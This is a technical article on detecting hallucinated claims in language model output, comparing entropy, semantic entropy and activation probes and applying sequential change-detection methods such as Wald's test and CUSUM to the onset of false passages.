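In the first row, the likely word contributes $0.97 \times 0.044 \approx 0.04$ bits and the three unlikely ones contribute $0.01 \times 6.64 \approx 0.07$ bits each. The second and third rows have the same entropy because they contain the same five probabilities. But the candidate words in one row make different factual claims, while those in the other are verbs that make nearly the same claim. A monitor that raised an alarm at 2 bits would interrupt both.

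Entropy also misses confident errors. If the model has learned the wrong year and gives it a probability of 0.97, the entropy is as low as it was for "botanist".

A system can compute entropy before the next token is drawn, though. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) points out that entropy doesn't depend on which token the software draws. It also works on some closed models, whose providers reveal the probabilities of only the 10 to 20 most likely tokens. In 180,000 tokens from a Mistral model, the candidates outside the top ten typically had a combined probability below 0.0001. By the paper's bound, ignoring them leaves out at most about 0.002 bits of entropy when the software draws from the 50 most likely tokens.

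Ignoring entropy on words that carry no factual content can reduce alarms over wording. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes an internal signal, taken from a band of middle layers, that is high on names, numbers and answers and near zero on function words such as "the". A verb like "studied" is neither a name nor a function word, so filtering by this signal might not help in the third row.

### Writing the claim again

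A more direct way to separate wording from fact is to go back to just before the claim and have the model write it several more times. If the year keeps changing, the model probably doesn't know it. The simplest score is the share of new versions that disagree with the original. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed, puts versions with the same meaning into one group and then computes the entropy of the groups:

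$$H^{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of versions in group $c$. The five verbs about mosses form a single group, so their semantic entropy is zero. The five birth years remain separate and keep their 2.23 bits (if the versions occur in proportion to the probabilities).

Measuring semantic entropy throughout a long answer takes a lot of computation. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) adapted the method by having the model write ten continuations from just before each name, date or similar item. GPT-4.1 then judged, for every pair, whether each continuation implied the other. Ten continuations make 45 pairs, so an answer with 60 such items needs 600 continuations and 2,700 comparisons, and generation has to pause at every item. A live system would also have to detect where each item begins,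 whereas the experiment used labels that already marked those positions. Like ordinary entropy, resampling misses errors that the model has firmly learned, such as a wrong year that it will write in all ten continuations.

Asking the model whether the sentence it has just written contains a hallucination takes much less compute, but Obeso and colleagues found that it works poorly on long answers. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia questions but only 0.58 to 0.68 on sentences from long answers. Training the models for this task barely helped.

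### Probes on activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and outputs a score. The simplest one that Obeso and colleagues trained is linear:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of activations at token $i$ in one layer, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one learned weight for each activation, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe is attached 95% of the way through the network, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. That layer has 8,192 activations per token, so the probe adds about 8,000 multiplications per token to the model's roughly 70 billion.

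They also trained a version with LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices inserted into the layers before the probe. The adapters let training change the activations as well as the probe's weights.

| Signal | What it measures | Access needed | Extra cost | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the drawn token was | Token probabilities | Almost none | With the token |
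| Entropy | How divided the model was over the next token | The 10–20 highest probabilities | Almost none | Before the token |
| Agreement among resampled answers | Whether the model repeats itself | Restarting from any prefix | Several continuations per claim | After a pause |
| Semantic entropy | Whether it repeats the same meaning | The same, and a model to compare meanings | Ten continuations and 45 comparisons per claim | After a longer pause |
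| Linear probe | Activation patterns typical of false claims | Activations and labelled examples | Almost none | One step after the token |
| Probe with adapters | The same | Model weights and labelled examples | Small | One step after the token |

### Labels and training

Training a probe requires long answers with the false tokens marked. Obeso and colleagues marked entities, such as names, dates, numbers and citations, because each occupies a definite span of tokens. The claims that FActScore extracts are reworded, so they no longer line up with the original text. The team assembled about 24,000 prompts on specialised topics, people, research literature and court cases, and asked models for as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then looked up each entity on the web and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to settle. Obeso and colleagues counted the last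 two as false.

To audit these labels, the researchers planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. The labeller caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. It missed the other 175 errors only because it never identified them as entities to check. In a separate check, a human annotator agreed with the labels for 42 of 50 entities (84%).

Wrongly flagging 15.8% of true entities matters a good deal when most entities are true. If one entity in five is false, 100 entities produce about 16 correct "false" labels and 13 wrong ones. A probe trained on these labels learns partly to recognise true entities that Claude couldn't confirm. Because the test labels come from the same source, flagging those entities is then scored as correct.

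Labels also tend to cover more than the actual mistake. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} a_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \mathrm{BCE}\Big(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\Big)$$

$\mathrm{BCE}(y,p)$ is $-\ln p$ when the label $y$ is 1 (false) and $-\ln(1-p)$ when $y$ is 0. The first sum runs over all tokens, with weight $a_i = 10$ inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. The second sum runs over entities and uses only the highest score in each.

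Suppose the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" score 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, which is about right if only the last is wrong. Before weighting, the first sum adds 8.4 to the loss for these tokens, because all four are labeled "false". The second adds only 0.1, because one token in the span scored high. For a true entity, the second sum adds little only if every token scores low. During training, $\omega$ starts at 0, because feedback on every token makes early learning stable, and gradually rises to 1.

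### Results on long answers

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87 and the version with adapters reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for each of the three uncertainty scores.

| AUC on Llama-3.3-70B | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
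| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical result is the most encouraging, because the training data contained no HealthBench answers and the probes' performance did not drop. The trivia figures look better partly because the test kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. On mathematics, each solution's score was the highest score of any of its tokens. Longer solutions have more chances of a high score, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so length may explain some of the mathematics result.

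Trivia questions are much easier to label than long answers, but they make poor training data for probes meant to detect false claims in long answers. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 AUC lower than probes trained on long answers, no matter how many examples they had. When probes trained on long answers were tested on trivia, the gap was under 0.05.

Adapters have the side effect of changing the text the model writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained without constraint cut the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 70.9% to 63.4%. They also lowered its win rate against the original model from an even 50% to 35.9%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions removed both losses and reduced the AUC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

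A probe also works on text that another model wrote, though it usually loses 0.02 to 0.04 AUC. An open model can therefore monitor a closed one, provided someone runs the open model over every token. This transfer suggests that the score mostly reflects the reading model's knowledge of the subject, not the writing model's uncertainty. Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, and every probe did worse on text from larger models. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) similarly reports that, across 14 models, those that wrote more accurate descriptions also tended to be better at locating false passages. A small monitor is thus likely to do poorly on text from a much more knowledgeable model.

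### What the remaining errors cost

At a threshold that flags 10% of the true entities in LongFact answers, the probe with adapters catches 72% of the false ones, the linear probe 65%, and semantic entropy 39%. In an answer with 60 entities, six of them false, the probe with adapters would flag about four false entities and five true ones, so more than half its flags would be wrong. If 15 of the 60 were false, it would flag about 11 false entities and four or five true ones.

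Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to decide when a model should stop answering, and tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped writing and said that it didn't know. For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 and right answers from about 21 to 10. The other four models lost between 46% and 71% of their correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this trade-off impractical for real use.

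Whether the intervention is worthwhile depends on the penalty for errors. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the intervention raises the total from about −34 points to about zero. At the penalty of 4 used in the previous section, it raises the total from about −198 to −28, which is still worse than the zero points the model would score by declining every question.

### The first token of a false passage

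When entropy does reveal an error, it does so mostly at the first token of the false passage. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, recomputed token probabilities from four open models for RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on source documents, with the unsupported or contradictory passages marked. Entropy separated the first token of a false passage from true tokens with an AUC close to 0.8, but for later tokens in the same passage the AUC was only slightly above 0.5.

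This is probably because the first wrong token becomes part of the prefix. A model may spread its probability over several medals Lindqvist could have won, but once it has written "Norrland", "Medal" becomes highly probable even though the claim is still false. The median false passage in this data was six to eight tokens long, so averaging entropy over a passage mixes one informative value with several nearly useless ones. A monitor that uses entropy should look for peaks. Since entropy is available before the software draws the token, the best time to act is just before the false passage begins, when there is nothing to retract.

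Snel and Oh report that first-token detection varied greatly between answers, and the models they tested are old. They also used true tokens in general as the comparison group, and most of those don't begin a name or number, so part of the 0.8 may come from models being less certain at the start of any name, true or false. Obeso and colleagues compared false entities with true ones and got about 0.71 from entropy, which fits that explanation, although their data were different.

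Onsets, the first tokens of false passages, are also rare. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) reports that a token in RAGTruth is false with probability 0.902 if the previous token was false, but 0.006 if it was true. Suppose a score detects half of all onsets and wrongly flags 5% of true tokens. In 1,000 tokens that each follow a true one, it would detect three of the six onsets and raise about 50 false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) therefore treats an onset as a change in a stream of scores, so that evidence can build up over several tokens (see the next section).

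Probes, unlike entropy, detect the later tokens of a false passage better than the first. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) trained classifiers on activations to mark where false passages began and continued. On continuing tokens, the F1 score reached 0.80 for one small model. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged tokens that are false, with recall, the share of false tokens that get flagged.) On first tokens, the best precision was 0.41 for that model and 0.54 for another. These results are compatible with Snel and Oh's because entropy reflects only the model's choice at one step, while the activations probably retain information about the wrong token after the model has written it. First tokens are also rare, which lowers precision on them. A system can therefore wait until the end of a name or date to use a probe, but it has to check entropy at the beginning.

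In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes on two models worked best before the first output token, but with AUCs of only 0.66 and 0.63. Once the model had produced text, its own output probabilities were a better signal than the probes. *DRIFT* (2026) ran a detector on partial answers to multi-step exam questions and found that AUC rose by only 4.9 points between the first 5% of the answer and the full answer. On short questions, *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) got better results at the end of the first sentence than at the last token, because the text after the answer often drifts or repeats itself. These tasks have one correct result, which the model may settle on early. In a biography, every sentence adds new facts, so a signal measured in the first paragraph is of little use for judging a date in the fourth.

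### Newer detectors

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest successor to Obeso and colleagues' probe, a two-stage system for Gemma-3-12B. One probe finds where each entity begins and ends, and a second estimates from the activations across the whole entity whether it is false. The second probe reached an AUC of 0.94 when Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the boundaries. During live generation, it used the first probe's boundaries and activations from a version of the model trained further with rewards from other probes (described in a later section). In this setting, at a threshold that had not been tuned for the test, 85% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 56% of the false entities.

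More elaborate probes have brought smaller gains than their headline figures suggest. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and report that AUC on long answers rose from 0.902 to 0.953. But at a 10% false-positive rate, recall rose only from 68.9% to 70.2%. Their linear probe also scored far above the 0.84 that Obeso and colleagues measured on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, and their accuracy figures are identical to their AUCs, which suggests a mistake in the table. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear and neural probes in twelve combinations of model and dataset and found differences of at most 0.01.

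Other detectors don't need access to the model writing the text. Itkin combines 33 features of each token, including whether it appears in the source document, whether its sentence contradicts that document, and how improbable it is under a small outside model. A simple classifier that scores each token separately has an AUC of 0.730, and a network that processes the tokens in sequence has an AUC of 0.840. But the network's F1 is only about 0.24 at a threshold of 0.5, because 5.6% of the tokens are false. The network also processes the answer in both directions, so it can't run until the text is complete.

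Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained separate models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to score every token of a finished solution to a math problem (*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*). On wrong solutions, the largest model had F1 scores of 64% to 69%, compared with 51% to 56% for a general reasoning model four times its size. On correct solutions, it flagged 1% to 4% of the tokens.

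Live detection now finds between half and three-quarters of fabricated names and dates in long answers, at false-alarm rates that some applications could tolerate. Those figures come from Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, which are much weaker than today's best models.

### False relations between real things

The main objection to these probes is that many errors contain nothing invented. One entity in Obeso and colleagues' data reads "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy and the year are real, so if the person was never elected, the only error is in linking the person to them. The labeller sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reliably cover such errors.

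Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, explain why false claims may be hard to detect. A model trained on many texts that mention Barack Obama and Chicago together can use that association to say correctly that he studied there or falsely that he was born there. They argue that activations show whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject, not whether the resulting statement is true.

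Researchers had two open models complete 12,293 short factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning that a learned link to the subject had produced it. They classed the remaining errors as unassociated. In LLaMA-3-8B, 16% of errors were associated.

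| AUC on LLaMA-3-8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |

By design, this sorting picks out errors that resemble correct recall, which explains some of the difference. But the sorting used only the effect of blocking, while the last-token probe used the activations. Even when Cheang and colleagues trained that probe on 1,000 associated errors and 1,000 correct answers, it reached only 0.69. Their prompts were single sentences, so the size of the problem in long answers is unknown. If it is similar there, a probe with an overall AUC of 0.90 could have a much lower AUC for associated errors.

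Associated errors, which probes detect badly, are also more common on the subjects people are most likely to ask about. For the least popular subjects, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated, so nearly three in ten errors were associated.

Some of the remaining errors occur even when the model knows the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists and separately asked about the two facts that decide the choice. One Claude configuration answered both factual questions correctly for 61% of the choices it got wrong. A score that measures only whether the model knows the facts would miss these errors, but a separate question about the claim might expose them. When Zhang and colleagues showed ChatGPT and GPT-4 their own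 snowballed claims in a new session, the models rejected most of the claims. Obeso and colleagues measured much weaker self-checks, but those took place in the original conversation, with the false text still in the prefix.

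## Adding up the evidence and deciding when to raise an alarm

A single token's score is weak evidence that a claim is false. False passages begin so rarely that if a monitor acted on every high score, false alarms would far outnumber the errors it caught. Combining the scores of several tokens before acting can reduce the false alarms, but the reader may see another false word for each token the monitor waits for. Statisticians have worked on the same trade-off since the 1940s, at first for factory inspection. Their methods show how to add up the scores, where to set the alarm threshold and how short the delay can be.

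### Wald's test

Suppose that an answer is either true throughout or false throughout, and a monitor has to find out which. Let $f_0$ be the probability density of the token score $x_t$ in true text and $f_1$ its density in false text. The evidence from token $t$ is the log-likelihood ratio

$$Z_t = \ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}$$

which is positive when the score is more typical of false text and negative when it is more typical of true text. If the scores are independent, the evidence from $n$ tokens is the sum $\Lambda_n = Z_1 + \dots + Z_n$. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A sum of 4.6 nats means that the scores are about 100 times as probable in false text as in true text.

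In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) turned this running sum into the sequential probability ratio test. The monitor keeps reading while the sum $\Lambda_n$ lies between two boundaries, $-b$ and $a$. It classifies the text as false if the sum reaches $a$ and as true if it reaches $-b$.

The tolerable error rates determine the boundaries. Whenever the sum reaches $a$, the scores so far are at least $e^a$ times as probable in false text as in true text, so the chance of reaching $a$ in true text is at most $e^{-a}$. Setting $a = \ln(1/\alpha)$ therefore keeps the chance of wrongly declaring true text false at or below $\alpha$, and the same argument gives $b = \ln(1/\beta)$ for the opposite error. Error rates of 1% put the boundaries at $4.6$ and $-4.6$. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, call bounds of this kind very imprecise. The sum usually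 jumps past the boundary instead of landing on it, so the real error rates are lower than the bounds.

In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates as Wald's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. For example, if a normally distributed score averages half a standard deviation higher in false text, a test with a fixed length needs 87 tokens to keep both error rates at 1%, while Wald's test needs just under 40 on average.

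Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025), in *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, applied the running sum to models that answer questions about images. Their method, MTRE (Multi-Token Reliability Estimation), uses a trained classifier to estimate, at each of the first ten tokens or fewer, the probability $p_t$ that the answer is truthful. It then computes

$$\sum_{t} \ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

and accepts the answer if the total is zero or more. MTRE thus keeps Wald's sum but drops his stopping boundaries. Its AUC was 9.4 points higher than that of a linear probe on the first token alone, and 12.1 points higher than that of asking the model whether its answer was true. The task suits Wald's set-up, because each short answer has a single label.

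Zollicoffer and colleagues assume that tokens are independent to keep the calculation tractable, but this can greatly overstate the evidence. If $p_t = 0.6$ at all ten tokens, the sum is 4.05 nats, or odds of 58 to 1 that the answer is truthful. If all ten tokens repeat the same clue, the odds are only 3 to 2.

### When the text turns false partway through

A biography usually starts out true and goes wrong later, so neither of Wald's hypotheses describes it. Suppose the biography of Marta Lindqvist contains the words "She taught at Lund University and won the Norrland Medal". She did teach at Lund but never won the medal, so the onset is at "won". Let the score follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 in true text and 2 in false text. The log-likelihood ratio then simplifies to $Z_t = 2x_t - 2$. With one token per word and invented scores, the evidence adds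 up as follows:

| Token | Score | Evidence $Z_t$ | Wald's sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.3 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| taught | 0.1 | −1.8 | −3.2 | 0 |
| at | −0.2 | −2.4 | −5.6 | 0 |
| Lund | 1.6 | 1.2 | −4.4 | 1.2 |
| University | 0.2 | −1.6 | −6.0 | 0 |
| and | −0.3 | −2.6 | −8.6 | 0 |
| **won** | 1.8 | 1.6 | −7.0 | 1.6 |
| **the** | 0.8 | −0.4 | −7.4 | 1.2 |
| **Norrland** | 2.5 | 3.0 | −4.4 | 4.2 |
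| **Medal** | 1.9 | 1.8 | −2.6 | 6.0 (alarm) |

With boundaries at ±4.6, Wald's test would accept the text as true at the third word and stop. Even if it continued, the true words would have lowered its sum to −8.6 before the error began, and four false words would raise it only to −2.6.

The British statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, now known as CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"). It resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

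$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The monitor raises an alarm the first time $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$, which is 4.6 in the table. The name "Lund" raises the sum to 1.2, and "University" would take it to −0.4, so it is reset to zero. From "won" onward, the sum rises to 1.6, falls to 1.2, rises to 4.2 and reaches 6.0 at "Medal", where the monitor raises the alarm. The detection delay is three tokens, and by then the false phrase is complete.

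*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) describes this procedure as starting a new test at every observation and raising the alarm as soon as any test rejects. In the example, the test that started at "won" triggers the alarm. CUSUM therefore also estimates the start of the false passage as the point just after the sum was last at zero. A system needs both the alarm and this position to erase the error.

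CUSUM works because the evidence drifts in opposite directions before and after the onset. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, express the upward drift as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one observation from false text provides:

$$D = \int f_1(x)\,\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx$$

The average increment is negative in true text and $D$ in false text. For the Lindqvist scores, $D$ is 2 nats per token. CUSUM can also detect much weaker drifts. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500. The rise is too small to see in a plot of the data, but CUSUM detects it 60 observations later. Halving the threshold would have produced a false alarm at observation 112.

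Some plausible scores have no drift. One is excess surprise, which measures how improbable each drawn token was compared with the average for that step. The software draws the token from the model's own distribution, so the average surprise at each step equals the entropy. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) shows that the excess therefore averages zero. When the model was choosing among five birth years for Lindqvist, the entropy was 2.23 bits, so the average surprise of the drawn year was also 2.23 bits, whether or not the model had learned when she was born. A CUSUM of excess surprise would wander up and down in both true and false text.

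### From accumulated evidence to a probability

A CUSUM total isn't a probability, so a designer can't compare it directly with the payoff thresholds for hedging or retracting. The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev proposed a rule that does produce one. It tracks $p_t$, the probability that the onset has already happened. If $\rho$ is the chance that a false passage begins at any given token, then

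$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{\tilde p_t}{1-\tilde p_t}\,e^{Z_t}, \qquad \tilde p_t = p_{t-1} + (1-p_{t-1})\,\rho$$

The first formula updates the odds with the token's evidence, and the second allows for a new onset at this token. The rule raises an alarm when $p_t$ passes a threshold.

For $\rho$ we can use 0.0044, the rate that *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* gives for real answers. In the Lindqvist sentence, $p_t$ is then 1.6% at "Lund", 33% at "Norrland" and 75% at "Medal". The CUSUM total of 6.0 nats at "Medal" corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 400 to 1, yet one alarm in four at this level would be false because onsets are rare. In the earlier snowballing example, with ten claims to go, a retraction was worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeded 22%. A monitor using that threshold would act at "Norrland", one token before the CUSUM alarm.

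### The shortest possible delay

A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, so any comparison of detectors has to hold one of the two fixed. Comparisons usually fix the average run length, which is the mean number of true tokens before a false alarm. A run length of 100 corresponds to a false alarm rate of 1%.

The delay depends on where the onset falls and on the scores before it. No single rule minimises the expected delay for every possible onset. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) therefore judged a rule by its longest expected delay over every onset position and every possible history of scores. For CUSUM, this worst case occurs when the sum is zero at the onset, since any positive sum is already closer to the alarm threshold.

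The bound that he proved follows from two quantities that have already appeared. Each of the overlapping tests inside CUSUM has at most an $e^{-h}$ chance of ever reaching $h$ in true text. Because one new test starts per token, the average run length is at least $e^h$ tokens, so a threshold of $h = \ln\gamma$ secures a run length of $\gamma$. After the onset, the sum grows by about $D$ per token and reaches the threshold in roughly $\ln\gamma / D$ tokens. Lorden showed that no stopping rule can do substantially better:

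$$\text{worst-case expected delay} \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}\,\big(1+o(1)\big)$$

The term $o(1)$ is an error that shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ grows. CUSUM reaches the bound in this limit, and Xie and colleagues cite later proofs that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal at every false-alarm rate. In the Lindqvist example, the bound is $4.6/2 = 2.3$ tokens.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds $2.3/D$ tokens to it. That is just over one token for the strong score in the example, but for the weak score from the section on Wald's test, where $D$ is 0.125, it is 18 tokens, which is longer than most false phrases.

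### How fast real detectors react

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Igor Itkin, June 2026) applies this theory to RAGTruth, the collection of answers based on source documents. The test set has 2,700 answers, of which 943 contain at least one false passage. The detectors use the same 33 features per token as Itkin's earlier detector.

To estimate $D$, Itkin fitted normal distributions to the features of true and false tokens, treating each feature as independent of the others, and obtained about 3.5 nats per token. At one false alarm per 100 true tokens, the floor is therefore

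$$\frac{\ln 100}{3.5} = \frac{4.605}{3.5} \approx 1.3 \text{ tokens}$$

A different estimator, which doesn't assume normal distributions, gave 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens. Both figures are rough, because the bound is exact only when false alarms are very rare, and one per 100 tokens is too frequent for that.

The study compared five detectors. One was a CUSUM that used the fitted normal distributions. Two scored each token separately, with a linear classifier and with a nonlinear one built from decision trees. The other two used a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the earlier tokens from one step to the next. The monitor either compared the network's output with a threshold directly or added it up with CUSUM. After tuning the thresholds to one false alarm per 100 true tokens, Itkin obtained these results:

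| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset (tokens) | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on fitted normal distributions | about 41 | not given |
| Linear score, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear score, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |
| Theoretical floor | 1.3 | – |

The best delay is about nine times the floor, and it leaves out the three-quarters of onsets that this detector missed. Charging each miss all the tokens that remained in the answer raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens, close to half the length of a typical answer. (The paper's abstract says that every detector caught under a third of onsets, but its results give 40% for the nonlinear score.)

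A monitor that raised alarms at random would also catch some onsets. Suppose it did so on 1% of tokens, in 120-token answers where the onset is equally likely at any position. Its first alarm would come at or after the onset about 28% of the time, with an average delay of about 35 tokens. The linear score is barely better, at 31% and 30.8 tokens. The recurrent CUSUM reacts much faster than random alarms, but it doesn't catch more onsets.

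The detectors also catch different onsets, so their delays aren't strictly comparable. A detector that catches only the most obvious errors will look fast. Oddly, the recurrent CUSUM catches more onsets, 32% instead of 19%, when the permitted false-alarm rate falls from one per 50 tokens to one per 200. This is probably because the study counts an answer as missed if the alarm comes before the onset, and a sensitive detector often goes off too early.

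### Why a better score matters more than adding up

Itkin split the drop from 30.8 tokens to 11.5 into three steps. Replacing the linear score with the nonlinear one, which uses no memory, saved 12.9 tokens, about two-thirds of the improvement. Adding up the nonlinear score with CUSUM saved another 4.5, about a quarter. Switching from CUSUM to the recurrent network saved 1.9 more, with a confidence interval that included zero. When Itkin retrained the detectors from five random starting points, adding up still saved 3.4 tokens on average, and the gain from switching to the recurrent network was still indistinguishable from noise.

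The theory explains why the score matters so much. A score produced by a trained classifier is not the exact log-likelihood ratio, so it extracts less than $D$ nats of evidence per token. If $m$ is half the gap between the score's averages in true and false text, and $\sigma_0$ is its standard deviation in true text, then for roughly normal scores the evidence it extracts per token is

$$I = \frac{2m^2}{\sigma_0^2}$$

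and the delay is about $\ln\gamma / I$. Because the ratio $m/\sigma_0$ enters as a square, a score that separates true from false tokens twice as well needs a quarter of the tokens. Measured on the data, $I$ was 0.35 nats for the linear score and 0.78 for the recurrent network. CUSUM can only add up the evidence that each token's score supplies.

At 0.78 nats per token, the formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, 4.5 times the floor. The observed delay was twice as long as predicted. The formula treats the scores as independent, but neighbouring scores in this data had a correlation of 0.94. A standard correction for correlation predicts 126 tokens, much too long. It applies to detectors that run for many times the period over which scores stay correlated (about 22 tokens here), and the successful alarms came well before that. Neither formula is reliable enough to set a threshold for real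 text, so a designer has to run the detector on a large body of true text and count the false alarms.

Recalibrating the score by a constant factor can't shorten the delay either. Suppose we double every $Z_t$ in the Lindqvist table. Fluctuations in true text double too, so we have to double the threshold to 9.2 to keep the same rate of false alarms. The CUSUM total is now 8.4 at "Norrland", just below the threshold, and 12.0 at "Medal", so the alarm still comes at "Medal". In the formula, $m$ and $\sigma_0$ grow by the same factor, so $I$ stays the same.

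Nonlinear calibration methods can change $I$, since they alter some scores more than others. The one Itkin tried raised $I$ by only 12%, which cut the predicted delay from 5.9 tokens to 5.3. For a detector that compares each token's score with a threshold, even nonlinear calibration makes no difference if it preserves the order of the scores, because the same tokens end up above the adjusted threshold. Calibration therefore does little to shorten the delay, but a system still needs calibrated probabilities to choose between hedging and retracting.

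Several more ambitious changes also failed. Generating five alternative answers and measuring how far they contradicted each sentence added information to the features, but the retrained detector was no faster. Training the network to produce steadier scores on true text reduced both $\sigma_0$ and $m$. A CUSUM that used the network's full internal state instead of its single output had a delay of 12.7 tokens, no better than before.

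The likely reason is that the estimate of 3.5 nats mostly reflects differences in how widely the features vary, while an ordinary CUSUM responds to a shift in their average. The shift in averages alone accounts for 0.40 nats per token, and with that figure Lorden's formula gives a floor of 11.5 tokens instead of 1.3. The recurrent network can beat that floor because it combines features across tokens into more informative ones. A CUSUM designed to detect differences in variation caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the best single-token score, though only on text from open models. Itkin suggests that a model's activations may supply features whose averages differ more. The strong results of probes on names and dates make this plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

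### One false alarm per 100 tokens is a lot

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds strict, but it applies to each token, and an answer has many tokens. If alarms on different tokens are independent, the chance that a true answer of 120 tokens triggers at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{120} \approx 0.70$$

The test set contains 1,757 answers without a false passage. At this rate, about 1,230 of them would set off an alarm. The detectors caught the start of the false passage in 226 to 377 of the other 943 answers. A system that ended the answer at every alarm would cut short at least three sound answers for each error it caught in time.

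Someone deploying a monitor is more likely to start with the share of sound answers they are willing to interrupt. The table converts that share into a run length for 120-token answers. It also gives the delays for $D = 3.5$ (the floor) and for the 0.78 nats the recurrent network extracted.

| Sound answers with a false alarm | True tokens per false alarm | Floor (tokens) | Predicted delay, recurrent network (tokens) |
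|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| 20% | about 540 | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| 5% | about 2,340 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | about 11,900 | 2.7 | 12.0 |

The predicted delay only doubles from the first row to the last, while false alarms become over a hundred times rarer. But the observed delay was already twice the prediction at one false alarm per 100 tokens, and the predictions apply to passages that stay false until the alarm. With a stricter threshold, the detector may miss short false passages entirely. At one false alarm per 200 tokens, the linear score caught only 20% of onsets, down from 31%.

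The same number of false alarms affects fewer sound answers when the alarms cluster in a few of them. Their duration matters too. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports the average length of an unbroken run of false alarms, which distinguishes brief errors from persistent ones.

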